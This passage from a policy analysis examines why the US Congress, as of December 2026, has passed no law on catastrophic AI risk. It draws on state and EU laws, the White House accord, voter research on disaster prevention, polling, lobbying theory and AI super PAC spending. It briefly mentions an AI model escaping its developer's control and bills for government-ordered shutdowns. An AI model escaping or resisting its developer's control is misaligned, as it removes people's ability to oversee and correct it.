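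Adding up the bills would overstate what Congress is considering, because many are alternative ways to do the same job. Hawley and Blumenthal would put the Energy Department in charge of testing, while the three bills in the table would use the Commerce Department. Ted Lieu's bipartisan "kill switch" bill would let Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). A September draft from Senate negotiators would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Congress is unlikely to want several departments with the power to halt the same model.

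### Laws in force

Outside Congress, several legislatures have finished the job of passing a law.

| Law | Main duties for developers of the most capable models | Largest fine | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Test models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, protect models from theft | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties began in August 2025, and fines became possible in August 2026 |
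| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety plan and follow it, report critical incidents, leave whistleblowers unpunished | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a safety plan and follow it, report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Signed in December 2025, with effect from January 2027 |

The European Union added its rules for these models late, when lawmakers had to rework the Act after ChatGPT appeared (CSIS, *Toward a Federal Framework*). The strictest duties apply to models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Companies have until August 2027 to make models they released before August 2025 comply. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing another part of the Act, on high-risk uses such as screening job applicants.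 The duties in the table are separate from that proposal.

The European fines are much larger than the American ones. A company with $20 billion in turnover could owe up to $600 million under the EU Act, compared with up to $1 million for a violation in California. The Commission can also order a company to withdraw a model, which neither state can do. SB 53 is mostly useful for the disclosure it requires, because a company that has published a safety plan is legally required to follow it.

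California's legislature had passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have required developers to be able to shut their models down, to hire auditors, and to hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similar harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting that it covered only the largest models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. A count of enacted laws leaves out SB 1047, which makes it look as if California's legislators did nothing about AI catastrophe that year.

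Illinois also passed a frontier safety bill in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Federal pre-emption makes such state laws harder to count. The July version of FRONTIER would have barred states from adding their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk, and its official summary lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. If it had passed, the number of federal laws would have risen from zero to one, while the most relevant parts of three state laws would have been at risk. The three December proposals would leave stronger state laws in place, but the dispute over pre-emption is unresolved.

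Congress has passed AI laws on other subjects. The Take It Down Act of 2025 made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including fakes made with AI. Many pending bills are similar, such as one in Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) against using AI to impersonate people for fraud. These measures may be worthwhile, but they should not be counted as action on AI catastrophe because they would do nothing about a model that helped somebody make a biological weapon or escaped its developer's control.

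Winter and Bullock's list of low-cost measures is probably the fairest benchmark for rules. SB 53 already contains several of them, but as of early December 2026 Congress had not put any of those into a law for frontier developers. That looks like a shortfall even on low estimates of the risk. Licensing or a ban would need a separate justification.

### What the White House has done without a law

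A count of statutes also misses what presidents do on their own. In mid-2026 OpenAI limited the launch of new models to a small group of partners at the US government's request. On 8 July Axios reported that the Trump administration had allowed the company to launch GPT-5.6 broadly. In the Center for American Progress's view, this is when government approval of releases became a formal practice, although Congress had never voted for it. Hashim and colleagues think MONITOR would in effect write the practice into law.

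On 29 September 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have since agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Much of this resembles what the July version of FRONTIER would have required.

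If the accord works, Congress gives up less by waiting. Suppose a law would lower everyone's risk of death by 0.01 percentage points, worth $330 billion on the earlier figures, and the accord achieves 60% of that reduction. The law would then add only $132 billion. But if there is an even chance that the companies or a president will abandon the accord before it does any good, its expected contribution drops to 30%, and the law would add $231 billion.

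That second possibility worries supporters of legislation. Shortly before the accord, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups told Senate leaders that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, argued that requiring independent monitors at every company would take legislation. Developers outside the accord have not made its commitments. Anyone can first check the companies' new promises on 31 December, when all six should have hired their auditors.

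## Testing whether voters reward prevention

Many of the measures Congress has left out of the law would cost taxpayers almost nothing, so price doesn't explain the omission. A popular explanation is that politicians want to win re-election, and voters rarely reward them for preventing a disaster. That could be because voters don't want prevention or because they never notice it, and each problem would need a different remedy.

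### A legislator's calculation

Suppose a disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year and would do $100 billion of damage. A proposed law would halve the risk and cost $200 million a year. On average, it would prevent $500 million of damage a year (0.5% of $100 billion), two and a half times its cost.

A member of the House of Representatives serves for two years. The chance of the disaster happening in that time is 1 − 0.99², or about 2%, and the law would cut it to about 1%. Suppose the member loses one percentage point of the vote by supporting the law, because people notice the tax that pays for it, and would lose 20 points if the disaster happened. Supporting the law then saves the member about 0.2 points on average (1% × 20) but loses them a full point, so a member who thinks only about the next election will vote against it.

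The member would also get no credit if the law worked. Suppose 100 legislatures facing this risk passed the law. Over two years, it would prevent a disaster in about one place, a disaster would happen anyway in another, and the other 98 would have had no disaster even without the law. Voters in 99 of the 100 places would pay the tax and see no disaster, so they couldn't tell whether the law had prevented one.

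The result depends on how long voters remember the tax. If they forgot it after one election, a member who expected to serve for 20 years would save about 2 points over that time and should support the law. AI is a harder case because a 5% risk spread evenly over a century is only about 0.1% per House term, and because the worst outcome, extinction, would leave no voters to punish legislators for it.

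Political scientists call it **credit claiming** when politicians try to persuade voters that they personally brought about something good. Politicians also practise **blame avoidance**, and often work harder at it, since people tend to resent a loss more than they appreciate an equal gain. According to R. Douglas Arnold, who studied how members of Congress weigh credit and blame, voters credit or blame their representative for an effect only if they notice it, connect it with something the government did, and see that the representative had a part in it. Arnold called an effect **traceable** if it meets all three conditions.

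Voters can easily trace a relief cheque to the politicians responsible. The family has the money, it came from a named programme, and the local member probably held a press conference to announce it. When a disaster is prevented, voters have no visible effect to trace. They may still be able to trace the costs of prevention, because a company that delays a popular product can name the law responsible and the members who voted for it.

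Blame avoidance may also help explain why members introduced dozens of AI bills but passed none of those meant to prevent catastrophe. After a disaster, members can defend themselves by citing a bill they sponsored, and a bill that never passes has no effects for voters to resent.

### How voters responded to disaster spending

Natural disasters offer a way to test whether voters reward prevention, because they occur independently of politics and governments record what they spend before and after them. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) used data from nearly all of the 3,141 US counties for the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. For each county they recorded the vote share of the president's party, the damage from events such as storms and floods, and federal disaster spending in the three years before the election. They divided this spending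 into relief, which included grants to affected families and payments for lost crops, and preparedness, which included flood control, firefighter training and hurricane planning.

A simple comparison between counties would mislead, because a county on the Gulf coast differs from one in Vermont in many ways besides its hurricanes. Healy and Malhotra therefore compared each county with itself at different elections, after allowing for nationwide changes. In outline, their model was:

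vote share = county effect + year effect + *a* × damage + *b* × relief + *c* × preparedness + *d* × previous vote share

Healy and Malhotra measured spending as the natural logarithm of dollars per person plus one, so a rise from $1 to $10 counts for much more than a rise from $101 to $110. The estimate for *b* was 0.454. Raising relief in a county from $1 to $10 per person therefore gained the president's party 0.454 × (ln 11 − ln 2), or about 0.77 percentage points. They calculated that each extra vote cost about $27,000 in relief. The estimate for *c* was slightly below zero and not statistically distinguishable from zero.

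Yet in a separate analysis, Healy and Malhotra found that spending 1% more on preparedness over two election cycles reduced damage in the next cycle by about 0.105%. By that estimate, $6.7 million of spending prevented about $49.4 million of damage, or $7.37 for each dollar. Flood walls and similar works keep protecting people for years, though they slowly wear out. Including those later benefits, with a 4% interest rate and 6% yearly wear, raised the estimated return to about $15 per dollar.

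The $15 figure is very uncertain, since Healy and Malhotra's standard error implies a 95% range of roughly $3 to $27. They also point out that $15 is an average, and that the next dollar would probably save less because governments tend to do the most urgent projects first. But even $3 would be a good return, and from 1985 to 2004 the government spent an average of only $195 million a year on preparedness, compared with $3.05 billion on relief.

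Healy and Malhotra tested several reasons why voters might ignore preparedness:

- If a later president got the credit for slow projects, voters should have rewarded those that began and ended within one term, but they did not.
- If voters had short memories, spending in the last year before an election should have counted for more, but it had about the same effect as spending over three years.
- If small projects escaped notice, voters should have rewarded large ones, but they did not.

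Voters rewarded relief that went directly to individuals but gave no detectable reward for collective relief, such as clearing debris. Since clearing debris is also a form of cure, the results fit the explanation that voters reward money they receive themselves just as well as the usual summary of the study, that voters prefer cure to prevention. Only 0.4% of preparedness spending went to individuals, too little to show whether voters would reward prevention if it were paid to them directly. Testing AI models or licensing their developers would pay individuals nothing, so under either explanation it should win few votes.

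The finding applies only partly to Congress because it concerns presidents, who direct much of the disaster spending. In a preliminary look at Senate elections, Healy and Malhotra also estimated that preparedness had an effect near zero, but the estimates were imprecise. Relief doesn't always help a president's party. The federal government sent the Gulf Coast more than $94.8 billion after Hurricane Katrina in 2005, and the Republicans still lost heavily in the next two elections. Politicians sometimes fund prevention when voters can see it, as they did with airport security after the attacks of September 2001.

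### Whether voters dislike prevention or don't notice it

The county data show how people voted but not what they wanted, and Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) argue in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* that many scholars have confused the two. Voters cannot reward spending they have never heard of, and the news is far more likely to cover aid after a hurricane than drainage work before one.

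Gilens and colleagues surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and 2,104 in 2023. In 2021, 69% said the government should put disaster prevention ahead of relief, and 20% said the reverse. Majorities of Republicans, Trump voters and people with little trust in government also chose prevention. When asked about disaster spending before the survey had mentioned either idea, 30% of respondents brought up prevention in their own words and 33% brought up relief, which suggests that respondents did not choose prevention merely because it sounded responsible.

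The researchers also asked people to rate an imaginary governor seeking re-election. The governor had either raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for prevention, done the same to pay for relief, or avoided tax rises and cuts by not increasing spending. Paying for prevention won the governor 3.3 times as much additional support as paying for relief. It raised the share of people who would "definitely vote for" the governor by 9.9 percentage points, compared with 1.5 points for relief.

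This result and Healy and Malhotra's can both be right, even though they seem to conflict. Gilens and colleagues told survey respondents exactly what the governor had done, which made prevention as visible as relief. Healy and Malhotra studied ordinary elections, where nobody gives voters that information and prevention is mostly less visible. The survey respondents also gave up nothing by supporting an imaginary governor, and they were not a random sample of the public.

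Referendums are a useful check because people cast real votes and can read on the ballot what they are voting on. Gilens and colleagues found 11 statewide referendums on disaster preparedness in general elections between 1990 and 2022. Voters approved 82% of them, compared with 75% of statewide general-election referendums on all subjects over a similar period. If one more of the 11 had failed, the rate would have been 73%, so preparedness probably does about as well as other causes. One of the measures, a $4.1 billion flood-control bond in California, won 67% of the vote in Los Angeles County, although most of the money was for other places. However, that vote came a year after Hurricane Katrina, when floods were on people's minds.

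In *Ready When the Big One Comes*, Bechtel and Mannino (2021) asked 2,618 Americans to divide $100 million between disaster preparedness and relief. The median respondent in the main comparison gave preparedness 48%. Bechtel and Mannino stress that this is significantly less than half, while Gilens and colleagues cite it as evidence of support for preparedness. The second reading seems better, because Bechtel and Mannino also report that the federal government spent about 30 times as much on relief as on preparedness. Preparedness therefore received only about 3% of the total, far less than the median respondent gave it.

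Reading that better preparation could have cut Katrina's cost from $100 billion to $7 billion also led people to allocate about $5 million more to preparedness than those who had not read it. People affected by disasters were no more supportive of preparedness than anyone else, which is a reason to doubt the common assumption that voters will back AI safety once AI has harmed them.

Legislators may misjudge what voters want. Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022), in *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness*, found that the public was equally interested in preparedness and relief. State legislators thought their constituents cared more about relief, according to the 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*. Politicians who believe this have little reason to publicise their work on prevention. Voters then never hear of it and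 so don't reward it, which seems to confirm the belief.

Healy and Malhotra found suggestive evidence that publicity can lead voters to reward prevention. In the late 1990s, a federal programme called Project Impact gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million and involved local businesses and leaders in preparing for disasters. Between 1996 and 2000, the Democrats, who held the presidency, did 1.9 percentage points better in participating counties than elsewhere, though those counties may have differed in other ways too.

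Not every electorate spends too little on protection. Residents of a rich seaside town can see the flood wall and own the houses behind it, so they might even pay for more wall than they need. AI safety has no local equivalent, because a town cannot protect itself from an AI catastrophe on its own.

### Why an honest politician may still spend too little

Politicians could keep spending too little on prevention even if voters were rational and well informed. *Preventing Prevention* (Gailmard and Patty, 2019) presents a mathematical model of elections in which politicians know their own motives but voters do not. In the model, voters are certain that their representatives spend too little on prevention, yet they re-elect nearly all of them and would punish anyone who spent more.

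A simplified example, with invented numbers, shows how this could happen.

1. In 100 towns, 80 mayors are honest and 20 would take kickbacks from a company that builds flood walls. Half the towns need a wall, but only the mayors have seen the engineers' reports.
2. Honest mayors build walls where their towns need them, which makes 40 walls. All 20 crooked mayors build one. A third of the mayors who build are therefore crooked, compared with a fifth of all mayors.
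3. A challenger is as likely to be crooked as the average mayor. Voters who see a new wall are therefore right to prefer the challenger, even though most mayors who build are honest.
4. Honest mayors see this coming. Some decide not to build, because losing office might hand the town to a crook. Now an even larger share of the builders are crooked, so a wall looks worse still.
5. Eventually only a crook would build, so a wall would be proof of corruption. Crooked mayors who want to keep their jobs stop building too.

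All 100 mayors keep their jobs and no town has a wall, although everyone knows that half the towns need one. Voters can't easily fix this by promising to re-elect mayors who build, because by election day the mayor has already spent the money and voters are only deciding who should govern next.

For this to happen with AI, voters would have to suspect that politicians who support safety measures are serving somebody else. This is plausible because a costly licensing system could protect the largest developers from smaller competitors, so a member who backed one might seem to be helping the industry. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Quinnipiac University poll from September, found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

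The evidence that such suspicion holds back prevention is mixed. *When it Comes to Disaster Prevention Policies, Who Can We Trust*, from UConn Today, describes laboratory research on how voters lose trust when they know that leaders can profit personally from the policies they support. But the people Gilens and colleagues surveyed did not consider the risk of corruption an especially good reason to prefer relief over prevention.

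The model also fits expensive programmes better than cheap rules. A flood wall involves a large contract, which creates a chance to steal, whereas a law that makes companies publish their safety plans involves hardly any public money. Gailmard and Patty's argument may help explain reluctance to spend billions, but it does little to explain why Congress has not passed such a law.

### Politicians' own judgement of rare events

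These explanations assume that politicians understand the danger but neglect it because of how people vote. In *The complex politics of catastrophe economics*, Noll (1996) explored the simpler possibility that policymakers misjudge catastrophes in the same ways as other citizens.

Availability is the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. A plane crash in the news makes flying seem more dangerous, although one crash barely changes the odds. The same habit makes AI catastrophe seem less likely because there are no past examples to recall, and films about killer robots may make it seem like fiction. Overconfidence leads people to trust their own forecasts too much. It can affect legislators who are sure that AI is harmless as easily as those who are sure that disaster is near.

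People also respond differently to the same risk depending on how it is described. A 1% yearly chance of disaster sounds small enough to ignore, but over 50 years it amounts to a 39% chance (1 − 0.99⁵⁰), which sounds like something a government should deal with. A legislator who hears only the yearly figure might dismiss the danger without considering re-election at all.

Noll expected these habits to make governments spend too much on some kinds of disaster compared with others, neglect protection in favour of response, and distrust sound insurance schemes. The theory about voters also predicts that governments will neglect protection, so we can't tell from a low prevention budget which theory is right.

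Members who are about to leave office offer a better test. If fear of voters holds politicians back, they should become more willing to act once they no longer face an election. If they don't believe in the danger, retirement should make no difference. Mitt Romney's bill to create an AI safety office, introduced just before he left the Senate, fits the first prediction. One bill is weak evidence, though, especially since four other senators joined him.

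The burst of interest in Congress in September 2026 is also ambiguous evidence. The warnings may have swayed members directly, as the availability heuristic would predict, but members may also have been responding to constituents who had heard the warnings.

### What voters tell pollsters about AI

If voters were the main obstacle to AI safety laws, they would either oppose these laws or not care enough about them to change their votes. Polls show very little opposition. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 86% of adults wanted to require AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development, and 9% were against. 30% wanted AI companies to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. An AP-NORC poll found that 64% of adults, including 54% of Republicans, thought AI was developing too fast (Labow,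 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

These results undermine one assumption in the legislator's calculation, that supporting prevention loses votes. A member who backed safety standards would be agreeing with a very large majority. Support might well fall if opponents ran advertisements about lost jobs or competition with China, and the term "safety standards" is vague until a law defines it. But on this evidence, any political harm from backing such a law must come mainly from sources other than ordinary voters.

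It is much less clear whether anyone would vote on the issue. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) presents the most useful figures, from a survey of 3,008 registered voters for the magazine *The Argument*. In the survey, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all respondents thought extinction likely and left AI out of their top two.

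That leaves only about 2% of voters who both expected extinction and ranked AI that highly. Roughly 7% of people who thought extinction likely put AI in their top two issues (2 out of 27), compared with about 5% of everyone else (4 out of 73). Rounding makes both figures rough, but they suggest that people who expected AI to end humanity were hardly more likely than anyone else to treat it as a leading political issue.

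The headline "don't care" is an overstatement, because it would count someone who ranked AI third as not caring. Voters may also rank the problems they think politicians can solve, or choose "likely" on a survey without believing it very firmly. Whatever the reason, it would be a serious mistake to count the 27% as voters who will demand action.

That survey predates the warnings of September 2026. The table shows why it is difficult to conclude from later polls that alarm has risen sharply.

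| Poll | Dates in 2026 | What it asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jain, for *The Argument* | 29 May–3 June | Whether AI is likely to cause human extinction | 27% said likely |
| Jain, for *The Argument* | 29 May–3 June | Voters' two most important issues | 6% included AI |
| YouGov | 18–21 September | How serious the risks of AI are | "Very serious" for 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans |
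| Labow, for AP-NORC | 24–28 September | The pace of AI development | 64% said too fast |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Released 30 September | Concern that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% were very or somewhat concerned |
| Lange, for Reuters/Ipsos | 29 October–2 November | The top issue in the midterm elections | 48% of registered voters said the cost of living |

The gap between the 27% and Quinnipiac's 73% doesn't show that fear of extinction nearly tripled over the summer, because the two polls asked different questions. Someone who put the chance of extinction at 5% could honestly tell Quinnipiac that they were very concerned and tell *The Argument* that extinction was unlikely. Quinnipiac also surveyed all adults, whereas *The Argument* surveyed registered voters.

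When Quinnipiac repeated a broader question, 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. The title of YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) suggests a faster shift. Both could be right, because a person can become more worried about AI in general without expecting it to do more harm in their own daily life.

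### Where AI ranks among voters' priorities

The word "priority" causes a similar confusion. About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important priority in the government's approach to AI. Respondents were rating aims for AI policy, and could give several aims the same rating, so their answers don't show that AI mattered more to them than food prices.

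In polls that ask about the whole range of issues, however, economic concerns rank at or near the top. Almost half of registered voters named the cost of living as the top issue (Lange, 2026, *Nine things on US voters' minds ahead of midterm elections*). The Pew Research Center also found the economy in first place (Hartig, 2026, *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters*). The economy, healthcare and the war with Iran led the list Gallup published in late October (Saad, 2026, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*). In an AP-NORC survey, the economy and living costs came well ahead of AI (EconoTimes, 2026, *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms*).

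None of these results can be compared directly with *The Argument*'s 6%, because none comes from the same question. Voters' concern about AI may have risen a lot since June and still have been far below their concern about the economy. The polls do show that other subjects still led voters' concerns two months after alarming warnings from inside the AI companies.

As a rough calculation, suppose 300,000 people vote in a congressional district and one in ten of those who care most about an issue would switch sides over it. If 48% care most about the cost of living, it could move 14,400 votes. If 6% put AI near the top, AI could move 1,800, though some of those voters will be thinking about jobs or schools. The 2% who also expect extinction account for only 600 of those votes. A member of Congress in a very close race might still want them, but most members can safely ignore them.

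Voters who care about AI also have trouble knowing whom to reward. In Labow's figures, 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% said neither party could do a good job. With no clear difference between the parties, even a voter who considered AI the most important issue might choose between them on another issue, such as healthcare.

Opinion has moved faster on data centres, which people can see, than on AI regulation. For *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed largely the same people in early spring and in the summer, before the September warnings. The share who opposed new data centres in their area rose from 49% to 61%. The share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI rose from 65% to 68%, a change small enough to be due to chance.

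Residents can credit a politician for blocking a data centre more easily than for preventing an AI catastrophe, because they know where the data centre would stand and can find out who fought it. A legislator who wants credit from voters worried about AI may therefore win votes by opposing a local data centre, without making a catastrophe any less likely. Rising concern about AI could lead to more opposition to data centres without leading to a law on dangerous models.

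AI's low ranking among voters' concerns may not last. Jain compared AI with abortion before the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that had protected abortion rights nationwide. Polls had shown that ending those rights would be unpopular, but how badly it would hurt Republicans became clear only after it happened. Voters can rank an issue low even when most of them already hold a view on it, and a single event could make that view affect how they vote.

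A version of the experiment that Gilens and colleagues ran with governors would be a better guide to what voters would do now. Pollsters could describe a member of Congress who had voted for compulsory testing of frontier models, state the cost, and see how many people changed their vote. If many did, members would be overlooking an easy way to win support. A small shift would mean that the 86% who favour safety standards were giving members permission to act but very little reason to hurry.

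## Finding out who gains, who pays and who is organised

A legislator working on AI safety is likely to hear from the companies far more often than from the people a catastrophe would kill. Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) explains why a small group often gets its way against a much larger one, even when the larger one has more at stake.

### Why ten firms can outspend 100 million households

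Olson, an economist, applied the idea of free riding to political groups. A self-interested member counts only their own share of the group's gain when deciding whether to contribute. They will pay for a campaign if

*s* × *V* × *p* > *c*

Here *V* is what the policy is worth to the whole group, *s* is the member's share of that, *p* is how much the campaign raises the chance of success, and *c* is what the campaign costs.

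Suppose a bill would cost each of ten firms $1 billion and benefit each of 100 million households by $300. The firms would lose $10 billion and the households would gain $30 billion, so the country would be better off. Either side can run a $50 million campaign that shifts the bill's chances by 10 percentage points. A firm that paid for the whole campaign would save $100 million on average, twice what it spent, while a household that did the same would gain an average of $30.

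The households could split the cost at 50 cents each, for an expected gain of $30 each. But one household's 50 cents pays for only a hundred-millionth of the campaign, which is worth 0.00003 cents to that household. If the others pay, it gets nearly the whole benefit without contributing, and if they don't, its contribution is wasted. On these numbers, nobody with less than $500 million at stake has a selfish reason to give anything.

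Even the threat of death doesn't make a contribution to the campaign worth its cost to the person giving it. Someone who values their own life at $10 million and is certain to die unless the bill passes gets only 2 cents of value from each dollar they give. Fear can make people want a law very badly, but it doesn't make their own contribution any more likely to get it passed.

Firms are tempted to free ride too. If the campaign shifted the bill's chances by only 4 points, a firm acting alone would spend $50 million for an expected saving of $40 million, so none would do it. Together the ten firms would save an expected $400 million, so it makes sense for them to set up a trade association and pay $5 million each. Unlike the households, ten firms can negotiate this quickly and will notice if one of them doesn't pay.

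Olson allowed for exceptions. Very small groups can organise, as the firms do, and larger ones can if they force members to contribute or give them some private reason to join. For example, a trade union that offers its members legal help can also use their dues to lobby. According to the political economist Elinor Ostrom, the rest of the argument soon became known as the "zero contribution thesis". Taken literally, the thesis is wrong, since people give to causes they can't noticeably affect. It works better as a prediction about which groups will have money and staff.

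### Wilson's table

How much Olson's problem matters depends on how a policy spreads its costs and benefits. The political scientist James Q. Wilson set out the possibilities in a table. Contemporary Thinkers' *The Politics of Regulation* reports that he sent students to study government agencies in the late 1970s because he doubted the economic theories of the day, especially the theory that industries capture their regulators. The first example in each cell below comes from Stanford GSB's *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples* (2001), and the second is an AI policy that seems to belong there.

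| | Concentrated benefits | Diffuse benefits |
|---|---|---|
| **Concentrated costs** | *Interest-group politics*: telecommunications; a permit for a data centre | *Entrepreneurial politics*: closing tax loopholes; compulsory testing of frontier models |
| **Diffuse costs** | *Client politics*: river and harbour works; a tax break for data centres | *Majoritarian politics*: higher welfare payments; public money for a testing institute |

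Compulsory testing puts the costs on a few companies, while everyone shares the benefit. Wilson expected such laws to pass only when somebody, perhaps a campaigner or an ambitious senator, organised on behalf of people who would not organise themselves. He called these organisers entrepreneurs, which is why the cell is named "entrepreneurial politics".

A tax break does the reverse, concentrating the gains and spreading the cost. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) cites an estimate that a Texas sales-tax exemption for data centres now costs nearly $3.3 billion. That is a little over $100 for each Texan, too little for many of them to lobby against it, but a large sum for the companies that receive it. The theory predicts that legislatures will be too generous with such subsidies for the same reason that they are too slow with safety rules.

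Funding a government institute to test AI models costs each taxpayer very little. The $10 million that Congress allowed the American institute for 2024 came to about 3 cents per person, so we should expect little opposition but also little enthusiasm. A data centre's permit is more likely to meet opposition, because the people who live next to the site bear much of the burden and know that they do.

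The details of a law can change which category it falls into. Licensing would be entrepreneurial politics if it burdened every developer equally, but interest-group politics if large developers could afford the licence and small ones couldn't. A national law that only cancelled state safety rules would be client politics.

### Theories of regulatory capture

An industry has **captured** its regulator when the regulator serves the industry instead of the public. Stigler argued in 1971 that this is usual, because industries want regulation that keeps out competitors and can offer politicians votes and money for it. Peltzman (1976) added that politicians also need consumers' votes, so they favour an industry only until doing more would lose them more support than it gained, and the industry gets a lot but seldom everything it wants. In Becker's 1983 model, groups compete by putting pressure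 on politicians. The more a policy wastes, the more its victims gain by fighting it, so the most wasteful favours should be the hardest to keep. This protects the public only if the victims are organised. *Politics of Unregulation*, a law-review article, describes studies of many regulatory programmes that found large costs to society and small benefits to the public. Coglianese, writing about Stigler, concludes more cautiously that businesses with large stakes often get their way, though some fail altogether.

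Denzau and Munger argued in 1986 that voters who belong to no organisation can still influence legislators, because a legislator demands more in return for an unpopular favour. Suppose an industry offers a senator advertising that would win 10,000 votes in return for opposing a safety bill. If the senator's voters have never heard of the bill, the senator loses nothing by accepting. If they have heard of it and the senator would lose 15,000 votes by opposing it, the industry has to offer more or find another senator. Voters therefore get some protection without organising, provided they care about the issue and would notice how the senator voted. An industry that expects voters to disapprove should prefer to keep quiet about what it wants.

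### What AI companies spend on lobbying

OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying from July to September 2026, 61% more than in the same months of 2025. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) puts their total since the start of 2024 at about $37 million, about half of it in 2026. Older technology companies spend more. Meta alone spent $5.9 million in the same quarter, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). In the first quarter, 11 technology companies and their trade associations spent a combined $20 million, according to Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026).

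At their latest rate, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia would spend as much on lobbying in four months as Congress allowed the American testing institute for all of 2024. This comparison overstates the evidence for the theory, though, because the companies also lobby on data centres, export rules, competition law and much else. Their disclosures don't break down spending by subject, so spending against catastrophe rules may be a small part of the total.

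The totals also don't show what the companies lobbied for. Anthropic nearly tripled its lobbying spending in the first half of 2026, to $3.53 million, while OpenAI spent $2.22 million, according to Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, citing the *Financial Times*. Anthropic favours stronger safeguards than much of the industry, so treating all AI lobbying as opposition to rules would misclassify some of it.

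These sums are surprisingly small compared with what the companies are worth. OpenAI and Anthropic are each worth close to $1 trillion, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). A law that lowered the value of one of them by 1% would cost its owners $10 billion, more than a thousand times what the two companies and Nvidia spent on lobbying in a quarter. The companies may think that more lobbying would achieve little, or they may have expected Congress to do nothing anyway. The recent increase in lobbying fits the second explanation, since it came as Congress grew more interested in regulating them.

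### Two rival networks

Election spending shows more clearly what donors want. In the United States, a **super PAC** may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to the tracker Tech Influence Watch, cited in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026).

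The largest network, Leading the Future, started in August 2025. It supports light regulation and a single national standard that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, together gave another $25 million. By April 2026 Leading the Future and its affiliates said they had raised more than $140 million (Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026)). These four donors therefore supplied around half of the money. Olson predicted this sort of arrangement, in which the members with the most at stake pay and the rest of the industry benefits for free.

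Public First, the rival network, wants stronger safeguards and opposes overriding state laws unless the national ones are adequate. In February Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to a related non-profit, saying it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" (WYSU, 2026). *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred the non-profit from spending the gift on elections. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, separately gave $1 million to the super PAC network.

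Each network has one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans, as the cryptocurrency industry does. The networks want allies in whichever party wins. Voters therefore can't tell what a group wants from the party of the candidate it supports.

The advertisements don't always reveal a funder's interest in AI either. In Texas, part of Leading the Future spent about $372,000 on an advertisement for Chris Gober, who won the Republican nomination for a House seat. It called him a "MAGA warrior" who "knows how to win a fight". The Texas Tribune (2026) found that it didn't explicitly mention AI, only technology investment to "defeat China". Denzau and Munger would expect an industry to advertise this way if it doubted that voters shared its views on AI.

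### The New York primary

The networks' biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member who co-wrote the state's RAISE Act on frontier AI safety. In June 2026 Bores sought the Democratic nomination for New York's 12th Congressional District. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Including other groups' money, outside spending passed $40 million, making the race the most expensive House primary of the year.

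Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). People draw opposite lessons from this. Leading the Future stopped its target, but the side with nearly twice as much money lost, and the industry's critics got a winner who agreed with them on much of the issue. Leicht, in *The Flood*, describes Lasher as the likely nominee from the start, in which case the spending may have changed only how many New Yorkers had heard of Bores.

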